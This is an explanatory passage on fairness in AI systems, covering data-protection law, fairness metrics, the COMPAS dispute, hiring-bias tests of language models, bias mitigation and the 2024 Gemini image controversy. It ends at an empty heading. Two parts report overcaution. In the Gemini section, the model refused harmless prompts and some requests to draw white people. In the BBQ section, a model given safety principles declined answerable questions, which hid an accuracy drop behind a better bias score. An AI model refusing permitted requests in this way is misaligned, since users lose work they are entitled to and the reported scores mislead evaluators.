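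European law makes the dilemma harder to resolve. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Disability usually falls under health, while sex and age are not special categories. The EU's AI Act originally added an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers (developers) of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring.

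Amendments that came into force in July 2026 widened this exception. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the new Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data where strictly necessary to address bias that is likely to affect health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. A bank that buys a credit model can now rely on the exception to test for ethnic bias itself, instead of depending on the vendor to do so.

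The conditions are strict. The organisation must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
- control and record who has access, and keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended;
- keep a record of why it needed the data.

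These rules address much of the worry about exposure, but they also complicate testing. An organisation that deletes the data after fixing a problem may have to collect it again to check whether the problem has returned, and the limit on sharing could make it harder to bring in an outside auditor. The larger weakness is that the exception is optional. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment creates no duty to look for bias. A company that would rather not know whether its system is biased can therefore cite privacy as a reason for not collecting the data, without breaching this article.

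### Datasheets

CSIRO advises teams to settle why, how and by whom data about people will be collected before they design a system. A datasheet records the answers for whoever uses the data next. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing it from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its properties and limits. Their questions cover seven subjects:

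| Subject | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | Which groups does it identify, and how many people are in each? |
| Collection | Did the people know about it, and did they consent? |
| Cleaning and labelling | What did the creators remove, and did they keep the raw data? |
| Uses | What should nobody use it for? |
| Distribution | Who may have a copy, and under what licence? |
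| Maintenance | Who corrects errors or deletes a person's data on request? |

A datasheet that explained how C4 was cleaned could have warned developers that the word filter removed a lot of African American English. Other researchers discovered this only after the collection was in wide use.

Many datasets now come with some documentation, but its quality is uneven. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 "dataset cards" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and data. A dataset card is a shorter version of a datasheet. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had something in every recommended section, compared with 8% for datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, where a creator would mention missing groups and known biases, had the least content. The companies behind the largest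 language models rarely publish their training data, let alone a full datasheet for it.

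## Measuring fairness and testing group by group

A team with a model and test data can compare how the model treats each group. The team has to decide what to compare, because a model can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another, and often no model could satisfy every such measure.

### Measures of fairness

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. Group A has 60 qualified applicants and group B has 30, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. In each group, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants (its true positive rate) and 10% of the unqualified ones (its false positive rate).

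| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 52% | 31% |
| Precision (share of those selected who are qualified) | 92% | 77% |

Selection-rate parity, also called demographic or statistical parity, requires the same chance of selection in each group:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B).

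The bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of selection for someone in group A. The model fails this test, with selection rates of 52% and 31%.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a measure called equalized odds, which takes qualifications into account. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

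P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B).

The model passes. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the first equation.

Equal precision, or predictive parity, starts from the people the model selected and compares how many were qualified:

P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B).

The model fails the test of equal precision, because 92% of the people it selects from group A are qualified, compared with only 77% from group B. For a model that produces scores, the related measure is calibration, which requires people with the same score to be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. Even with calibrated scores, precision can differ between groups if the selected people in one group tend to score further above the cut-off.

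Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express the idea that similar people should get similar treatment as

D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ d(*x*, *y*).

Here d(*x*, *y*) is how much two people, *x* and *y*, differ in ways that matter for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(*x*) is person *x*'s chance of each outcome, and D is the gap between the two people's chances. If two applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. The table above cannot show whether the employer's model meets this condition, because it contains only group totals.

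### The four-fifths rule

US employers often compare selection rates with a rule of thumb from federal guidelines issued in 1978. The impact ratio is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

A ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, though it is not a legal definition of discrimination. In the example, the ratio for group B is 0.31 / 0.52 = 0.60.

The ratio does not account for how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, imagine two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have flagged it for bias against men.

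A significance test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. With selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, group sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, and an overall selection rate *p* for the two groups together, the usual test calculates

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

If the groups had equal chances, *z* would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. For groups A and B, *p* is 83/200 = 0.415 and *z* is 3.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. For Raghavan and Kim's firms, *z* is 1.6 with 100 applicants of each sex and 0.5 with ten. Neither reaches the usual threshold of 1.96, although the same selection rates with 1,000 applicants of each sex would give a *z* of 5.2.

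Under the full rule in the EEOC (2024) regulations, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as evidence if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small. In 2019 guidance, OFCCP, the US office that oversees federal contractors, used the *z*-test for samples of 30 or more people and Fisher's exact test for smaller samples. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies both the ratio and the *z*-test to each job in a large study of deployed hiring models.

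### Why the measures conflict

The employer's model has the same error rates in both groups but unequal precision. Group B has more unqualified applicants, so a 10% false positive rate lets through seven of them instead of four, and there are fewer qualified people to outnumber them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. If *p* is now a group's base rate, then

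false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate.

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the employer improves the model for group B until its precision is also 92%, and the model still selects 24 qualified people. It can then select only two unqualified people. The false positive rate in group B falls to 2.9%, compared with 10% in group A, so the error rates no longer match. The model now selects 26 people from group B, and the impact ratio drops from 0.60 to 0.50.

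To equalize selection rates, the employer would have to choose 52 people from group B. At least 22 of them would be unqualified, so precision could be no higher than 58%. Even a perfect model would fail the four-fifths rule here, because it would select 60 people from group A and 30 from group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They set three conditions:

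- Among people with a score of 70%, 70% are qualified, and likewise for every other score, in each group.
- Qualified people have the same average score in each group.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

The example shows why these conflict. Under the first condition, a group's average score must equal its base rate. Let *q* be the average score of qualified people and *u* that of unqualified people, the same in both groups. Then

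0.6*q* + 0.4*u* = 0.6 and 0.3*q* + 0.7*u* = 0.3.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *q* − *u* = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0, which is perfect prediction. The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the groups to have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result holds for any method of scoring, including human judgment.

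### The COMPAS dispute

An argument about COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, prompted both proofs. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
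|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS and was later renamed equivant, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that the scores were equally predictive for both races, which the similar precision supports. ProPublica answered that the wrong predictions still hurt Black defendants more.

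Both sides had their figures roughly right but were using different measures. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ this much, any tool with equal precision must have unequal error rates, whatever the cut-off. That inequality can still cause harm. Suppose a court detained everyone rated higher risk for ten months longer than everyone else. Among defendants who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would spend about two months longer in jail on average than white defendants, because their false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher.

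The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, COMPAS could have equal precision in predicting arrests and still overstate Black defendants' risk of committing crimes. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which inflated the base rates and precision but not the two error rates that ProPublica emphasised.

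### What argues for each measure

Selection-rate parity can be measured without a record of who was qualified, which helps when that record is missing or reflects past discrimination, as the ratings in the hospital's hiring data did. But an employer can achieve parity by choosing carefully from group A and at random from group B. Dwork and colleagues warn that it could also choose weak candidates from group B on purpose, so that their failure seems to justify future discrimination. Raghavan and Kim therefore accept selection rates as a way to spot possible discrimination afterwards, but object to developers using them as the sole target when building a model.

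Requiring equal error rates across groups protects people who deserve a good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. A perfectly accurate model meets this requirement, so the requirement does not penalise accuracy. Hardt and colleagues add that it gives lenders a reason to collect better information about groups they predict poorly, because they can no longer leave those applicants to bear the consequences of the lenders' uncertainty.

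In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object that accurate scores naturally produce unequal error rates when groups differ in risk. Suppose a lender scores each applicant's chance of repaying as either 80% or 20%, and the scores are calibrated for both groups. Of 100 applicants in each group, 50 in the first and 20 in the second have the higher score. If the lender approves only these applicants, it approves 40 of the 50 people in the first group who would repay, but only 16 of the 32 in the second. To equalise these rates, it would have to lend to some people with a 20% chance of repaying or refuse some with an 80% chance.

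This is a serious objection if the lender already has the best information it can get. If it doesn't, the 16 good borrowers it refused in the second group are a reason to look for better information.

Calibration is meant to ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, anyone using the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. But calibration is a weak safeguard against discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants and scores everyone by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If, within each neighbourhood, people of different races default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away reliable borrowers who live in poor areas.

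Individual fairness would forbid this if the bank had to count people with similar finances as similar. Deciding who counts as similar is difficult. Two students with the same exam mark are similar if only the mark matters, but perhaps not if one went to a much worse school. Dwork and colleagues call defining similarity one of the most challenging parts of their proposal, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might do it. They want the definition to be public.

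For most decisions about jobs and loans, equal opportunity seems a good starting point when the outcome data are reliable, because the main harm is wrongly refusing a qualified person. When the outcome data are doubtful, differences in selection rates are a useful warning sign. A team should also report precision or calibration, because a reader who sees only one measure can't tell what the team gave up to satisfy it.

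### Objections to formal measures

Corbett-Davies and Goel advise against using any of these measures as a design target. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits where these improve the estimate, and applying the same cut-off to everyone. This avoids knowingly misclassifying people to equalise a statistic. The approach depends on accurate risk estimates, and they accept that biased labels, missing information and unrepresentative data can distort these. They also accept that a single cut-off is sometimes the wrong policy, for example if lending on easier terms to a poorer group would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

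Green argues that the measures conflict because they cover only the moment of decision and take the differences between groups as given. He proposes reducing the inequalities that make base rates differ, and reducing the harm to people who receive unfavourable predictions. For instance, a court might respond to a high risk score by offering drug treatment instead of jail, so that a false positive would do much less damage. Such changes can make the conflict between measures less harmful, but the mathematical result still holds, and a lender deciding on applications this month still has to choose a cut-off.

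### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each group, as the Gender Shades study did for face classification. It can show which group a system fails and how, provided the labels are sound. The cost-based health algorithm's labels were unsound because they used spending on care as a measure of medical need.

As the General Motors case showed, testing one trait at a time can miss bias against people with a particular combination of traits. A tool might select 60% of Black men and white women but 40% of Black women and white men, with 100 people in each of the four groups. The selection rate would be 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but the impact ratio for Black women would be 0.67.

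Small groups make such testing difficult. If a system makes mistakes on a share *e* of *n* test cases, an approximate 95% interval for its true error rate is

*e* ± 1.96 × √[*e*(1 − *e*) / *n*].

If a group has 50 cases and a measured error rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 18%, or from about 4% to 21% with a method better suited to small samples. The group's true error rate could therefore be half or nearly double the measured rate. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many cases, and estimating the rate to within two percentage points requires about 860 cases.

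A test set that seems large soon divides into groups of this size. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 96 combinations, so 5,000 records would average 52 per combination, with far fewer for rare ones. Testing 96 groups also produces false alarms, since about five would differ "significantly" at the 5% level even if the system treated everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

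A team should therefore decide in advance which combinations matter most, collect extra test cases for them, and publish the intervals with the results. If the interval is wide, the team doesn't know whether there is a gap.

### Name-swap and dialect tests

A language model can produce any text, so there is often no fixed set of correct answers from which to calculate error rates. Researchers instead change a detail that signals group membership and see whether the output changes. In a name-swap test, they give a model two résumés that are identical except for the name, which is common among white Americans on one and among Black Americans on the other. The method comes from experiments on human employers. In one experiment, with about 83,000 applications to large US companies, distinctively Black names lowered the employer response rate by 2.1 percentage points.

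Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with 14 language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs and asked for a yes or no on whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Only pairs that got different answers affect the measured gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. It also favoured men. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of these nine results were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

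| Model | Race gap in interviews (percentage points) | Gender gap in interviews (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

Among the later models, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, at 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues think the training developers do after the initial learning stage first reversed the bias and later reduced it. Their explanation fits OpenAI's models, but the experiment did not examine training, and several 2026 models still favoured Black names. A preference for women or minority applicants is also unequal treatment, and a white man who loses an interview because of it has the same complaint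 as a Black woman who loses one because of the opposite preference.

Other tests still find an advantage for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a suitable salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. Besides names, however, the versions differed in pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

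The researchers tested four of the models on 300 résumés, using the same descriptions for both sexes. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the models when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were told to act as a senior expert. Differences by race were less consistent. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model could favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less.

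Keita and colleagues also review earlier tests with mixed results. In one, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and rated women higher but Black men lower. Averages by sex or race alone would obscure this pattern. In another, GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it included awards related to disability.

A dialect test changes the dialect of a passage but keeps its meaning. For example, "She be working late" in African American English means roughly "she usually works late". In a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, models suggested less prestigious jobs for writers of African American English. A model that treats Black-sounding names well might therefore still disadvantage Black applicants because of how they write. The study covered models no newer than GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

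### Stereotype benchmarks

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) explains that half the questions in BBQ, the stereotype test used in Anthropic's public-constitution experiment, lack the information needed to answer them. A passage might mention a man and a woman who both applied to teach at a preschool, then ask who is a bad preschool teacher. The correct answer is "unknown". In the other half, the passage contains the answer, which may match or contradict the stereotype.

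*MASCRDM* (2026) gives the standard scoring method. Let *r* be the share of a model's answers, other than "unknown", that match the stereotype. For questions without enough information,

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2*r* − 1).

The score runs from −1 to 1, though some researchers multiply it by 100. If a model correctly answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 15 of the other 20, *r* is 0.75 and the bias score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

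A model can get a good bias score by declining to answer questions, even when the passage contains the answer. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports that one model was right on 25.7% of the questions without enough information and 86.9% of the answerable ones. When the researchers gave it written safety principles, its accuracy rose to 92.4% on the questions without enough information but fell to 48.8% on the answerable ones. Its bias score on the questions without enough information improved from 0.25 to 0.04. A developer who published only that score would hide the drop in accuracy on answerable questions.

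Results also depend on wording and culture. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version of BBQ for Bangladesh, uses the answer "not enough information" because models in a pilot almost never chose a literal translation of "unknown".

### When ignoring a difference is an error

BBQ rewards a model for not guessing from group membership, but sometimes the correct answer depends on the group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US law on compulsory military service, which applies to men and not women, so it is wrong to answer that the law treats both sexes alike. The paper's test has 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some concern facts like this one, and others concern values, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than another. Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias may make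 this kind of error worse.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often recognise the relevant differences but take a shortcut by treating everyone the same. When the researchers made ten models identify any relevant difference before deciding, performance improved significantly on four benchmarks. This is clearly an improvement for factual questions, but on questions of value, a high score shows agreement with the people who wrote the test, and others may reasonably disagree with them.

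The same risk rating can correspond to different reoffending rates for women and men. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with that rating. A judge who treated the ratings as equivalent would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin adopted sex-specific tools because of this kind of difference.

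### From a benchmark to real use

Good benchmark results are weak evidence that a model will treat people fairly in a particular use. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of three tasks in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers but pronounced in salary negotiation advice. They also cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the hiring process. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates.

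Name-swap tests are closer to real use, but they have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Gao and colleagues used one prompt, short candidate profiles and one-word answers, and switched off the GPT-5 models' step-by-step reasoning. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026, and the recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were smaller ones, so the results can't show how those companies' latest and largest models would behave in an employer's own software.

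An employer can run a more relevant test itself by taking real job advertisements and résumés, using the exact prompt and model version it plans to deploy, and varying names, pronouns and mentions of disability one at a time. It should also submit some identical résumés twice, because a model may give different answers to the same request, and a gap between groups means little if it is no larger than that random variation. The employer should measure the output it will act on, because a test of the software's salary estimates, for example, won't show whether it ranks applicants fairly.

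## Correcting a disparity

A team that finds a gap between groups can change the training data, the way the model learns, or the cut-off for a decision. It can also train several models and pick the one with the smallest gap. Any of these may narrow the gap, but some improve results for one group by worsening them for another, and some leave every group worse off.

### Changing the data or the training

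If a team can't collect more records of the people its data lacks, it can make some existing records count for more. A common method, reweighting, gives each record

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Suppose an employer's training data covers 100 people in each of two groups, with 60 labelled qualified in group A and 30 in group B. Half of the people are in group B, 45% are qualified, and 15% are qualified members of group B. Reweighting gives each qualified person in group B a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15 = 1.5, and each one in group A a weight of 0.75. After weighting, 45% of each group counts as qualified, so group membership alone no longer predicts the label. This is an improvement if past managers underrated group B, but it teaches the model something false if the labels were sound. Amsterdam used reweighting on its welfare-fraud model.

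Another option is to add a fairness constraint to training. Instead of minimising error alone, the algorithm minimises

error + λ × gap,

where the gap might be the difference in selection rates, and λ sets how much accuracy the team will give up to reduce it. The team retrains with several values of λ and compares the results. A variant called adversarial debiasing adds a second model that guesses each person's group from the first model's predictions. Training penalises the first model when the guesses are right, so its predictions come to reveal less about the group.

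### Changing the cut-off

A team can also leave the model alone and give each group its own cut-off. Suppose a lender has calibrated scores for 100 applicants in each group:

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 10 | 30 |
| 10% | 20 | 30 |

At first the lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It then considers two changes.

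| | Same cut-off for both (50%) | Group B's cut-off lowered to 40% | Group A's cut-off raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved, group A | 57 of 63 (90%) | 57 of 63 (90%) | 45 of 63 (71%) |
| Good borrowers approved, group B | 30 of 45 (67%) | 42 of 45 (93%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| Total loans | 110 | 140 | 90 |
| Loans not repaid | 23 | 41 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 75% | 76% |

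Lowering group B's cut-off adds 30 loans. Twelve go to people who repay, and they clearly gain. The other 18 borrowers default, which costs the lender money and may damage the borrowers' credit records. Nobody in group A loses a loan, but the lender still refuses ten people in that group who have the same 40% score it now accepts in group B. Four of them would have repaid. If the lender had money for only 110 loans, the new borrowers would displace others. Treating equal scores differently by group may also be unlawful.

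Raising group A's cut-off narrows the gap to just under five percentage points without helping anyone in group B. It denies loans to 20 more people, 12 of whom would have repaid. Yet it reduces accuracy less than the other change, so software set to find the most accurate cut-offs with a gap of at most five points would select it.

### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making a better-off group worse off purely to close a gap. Its example is a hypothetical lung-cancer screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developers first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk. The system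 then misses more cancers in white patients without benefiting any Black patient.

Levelling down happens because reversing borderline decisions can change a group's rate a lot with little loss of accuracy, since the model is nearly as likely to be wrong as right about them. Raising the worse-off group to the better-off group's level means also reversing decisions that are more likely to be correct, which reduces accuracy more. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both closed gaps partly by lowering results for the better-off group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which hides this.

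Mittelstadt and colleagues think developers can rarely justify levelling down in practice, and that seems right for cancer screening. One could argue in its defence that people who share a system's failings have more reason to demand a better one. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose setting a minimum for every group. If the lender had to approve at least 90% of good borrowers in each group, it could not raise group A's cut-off and would have to lower group B's.

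In models that work on tables of data, such as credit records, correcting a disparity usually helps one group at the other's expense. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight correction methods on 44 tasks. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell substantially in 31.3% to 62.5%. Applying the best method to the disadvantaged group alone still benefited that group, without any loss to the other. The overall selection rate rose by only 0.01 on average. This is promising for a lender that can make a few more loans, but an employer with one vacancy can't hire an extra person.

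Meta's advertising system includes one of the few corrections that outsiders have tested in live use. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to reduce racial and gender skew in who sees housing ads. Its software compares the people who have seen an ad with those eligible to see it, then raises or lowers the ad's bids for later viewers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 pairs of identical ads, with the correction switched on for one ad in each pair. Racial skew was above 10% in all 18 uncorrected ads checked for it and below 10% in all 18 corrected ones.

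The corrected ads also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the ad. The settlement measures balance by the number of views rather than the number of people reached, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. Imana and colleagues showed that the losses were avoidable by splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

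### Choosing among equally accurate models

Training involves chance, for example in which records the algorithm sees first. Two models can therefore be equally accurate overall and still make different mistakes about different people. A team can use this to look for a less discriminatory model:

1. It sets a minimum accuracy that meets the business need.
2. It trains many models, changing only the random starting point or the sample of training records.
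3. It discards those below the minimum and picks the one with the smallest gap on data not used in training.
4. It checks the chosen model on a further set of data that played no part in the choice.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* adds that teams should compare different types of model as well as versions of one type.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million small models on lending, employment and mortgage data, at an estimated computing cost of $165. The gap in selection rates often had a spread of about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually had a spread of less than 5%. To decide when to stop, a team can compare the cost of one more model, *c*, with the value it places on reducing the gap by one unit, *b*. It should continue as long as

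*b* × expected reduction in the gap > *c*.

After about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. But Hays and colleagues used samples of 3,000 records, and lenders may have millions. Models trained on more data tend to vary less, so a real lender might gain less from the search.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases where an algorithm burdens one group more than another. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) support this mathematically in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, proving that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only above a certain level of accuracy, which few real models reach. Below that level, a model makes enough mistakes that some other model could spread them more evenly, though the proof does not show how to find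 that model.

Their experiments had mixed results. On a large set of US income records, picking the best of 100 models of one type cut the gap by about one percentage point on new data and raised accuracy by 1.2 points. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people, they found no reliable improvement. The model that looked fairest there was also the fairest on new data only about 1% of the time, no better than picking one at random.

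### Fixes that fail on new data

A correction can work on one set of data and fail on another. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) includes results for CLIP, a widely used image-recognition model, with and without a correction method called SFID. The results differed across three collections of face images:

| Images | Accuracy gap between groups (percentage points) | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
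|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Fell from 1.9 to 1.6 | Rose from 95.9% to 96.0% |
| CelebA | Fell from 16.0 to 13.7 | Fell from 67.4% to 66.4% |
| FairFace | Rose from 0.3 to 2.4 | Fell from 57.2% to 51.6% |

The method helped slightly on UTKFace, reduced the disparity on CelebA only by lowering performance, and made matters worse on FairFace. A developer who tested it only on UTKFace would have thought it safe.

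*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the performance of two common correction methods on unbiased test data varied greatly with how the researchers had divided people into groups. Corrections can also fail when a system is used on real applicants. The hiring-software company pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model it built, yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions they checked.

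### Correcting a generative model

Developers of chatbots and image generators have three main tools besides better training data. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples or ratings of the outputs they want. They can give it standing instructions, such as "do not assume a nurse is a woman". Or they can have software rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, for example by changing "a doctor" to "a South Asian woman who is a doctor".

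Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can have unintended effects. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to be less biased about gender. Overall bias scores improved, but on questions that didn't give enough information to answer, the models became more biased about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports similar side effects, both good and bad, the largest on questions about religion. In one run, a measure of the model's basic language ability fell by more than 20%.

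Instructions and rewritten prompts take less work and are easier to undo, but a general rule applies to every request unless someone has thought of the exceptions.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Image generators already had a reputation for stereotypes. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* cites a 2023 *Washington Post* investigation. Asked for "a productive person", one generator drew only white people, nearly all men, while the prompt "a person at social services" produced only people who appeared not to be white. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Gemini rewrote users' prompts to add diversity, as OpenAI's DALL-E 3 already did.

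Within three weeks, users were posting pictures from Gemini that were plainly wrong. A request for a German soldier from 1943 produced what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. "A US senator from the 1800s" produced apparently Black and Native American women, although the first woman served in the Senate in 1922. Users also complained about Vikings, popes and American founders who were not white. A former Google employee posted that requests for "a Swedish woman" or "an American woman" returned almost no white people. Gemini also sometimes refused to draw white people. Results varied, and when Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February, nearly all the people pictured were white men.

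Google apologised that day and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people the next. On 23 February its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) first reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had used those words to staff. Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines and more testing before launch.

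In August 2024, Google released a new image model, Imagen 3, and again let Gemini generate pictures of people, at first only for paying subscribers writing in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better test sets and testers' attempts to provoke failures, but gives no results for how the new model portrays different groups. Free users got the feature later, and *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* (Sharon and Brichtova, 2025) announced another new image model a year after the relaunch. The pictures of February 2024 are therefore weak evidence of whether current image generators over-correct or have slipped back into stereotypes.

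In studies of text models, Gao and colleagues found what looks like over-correction in many newer models' choices of whom to interview, while Keita and colleagues found that older models still suggested higher pay for men.

### Truth and diversity

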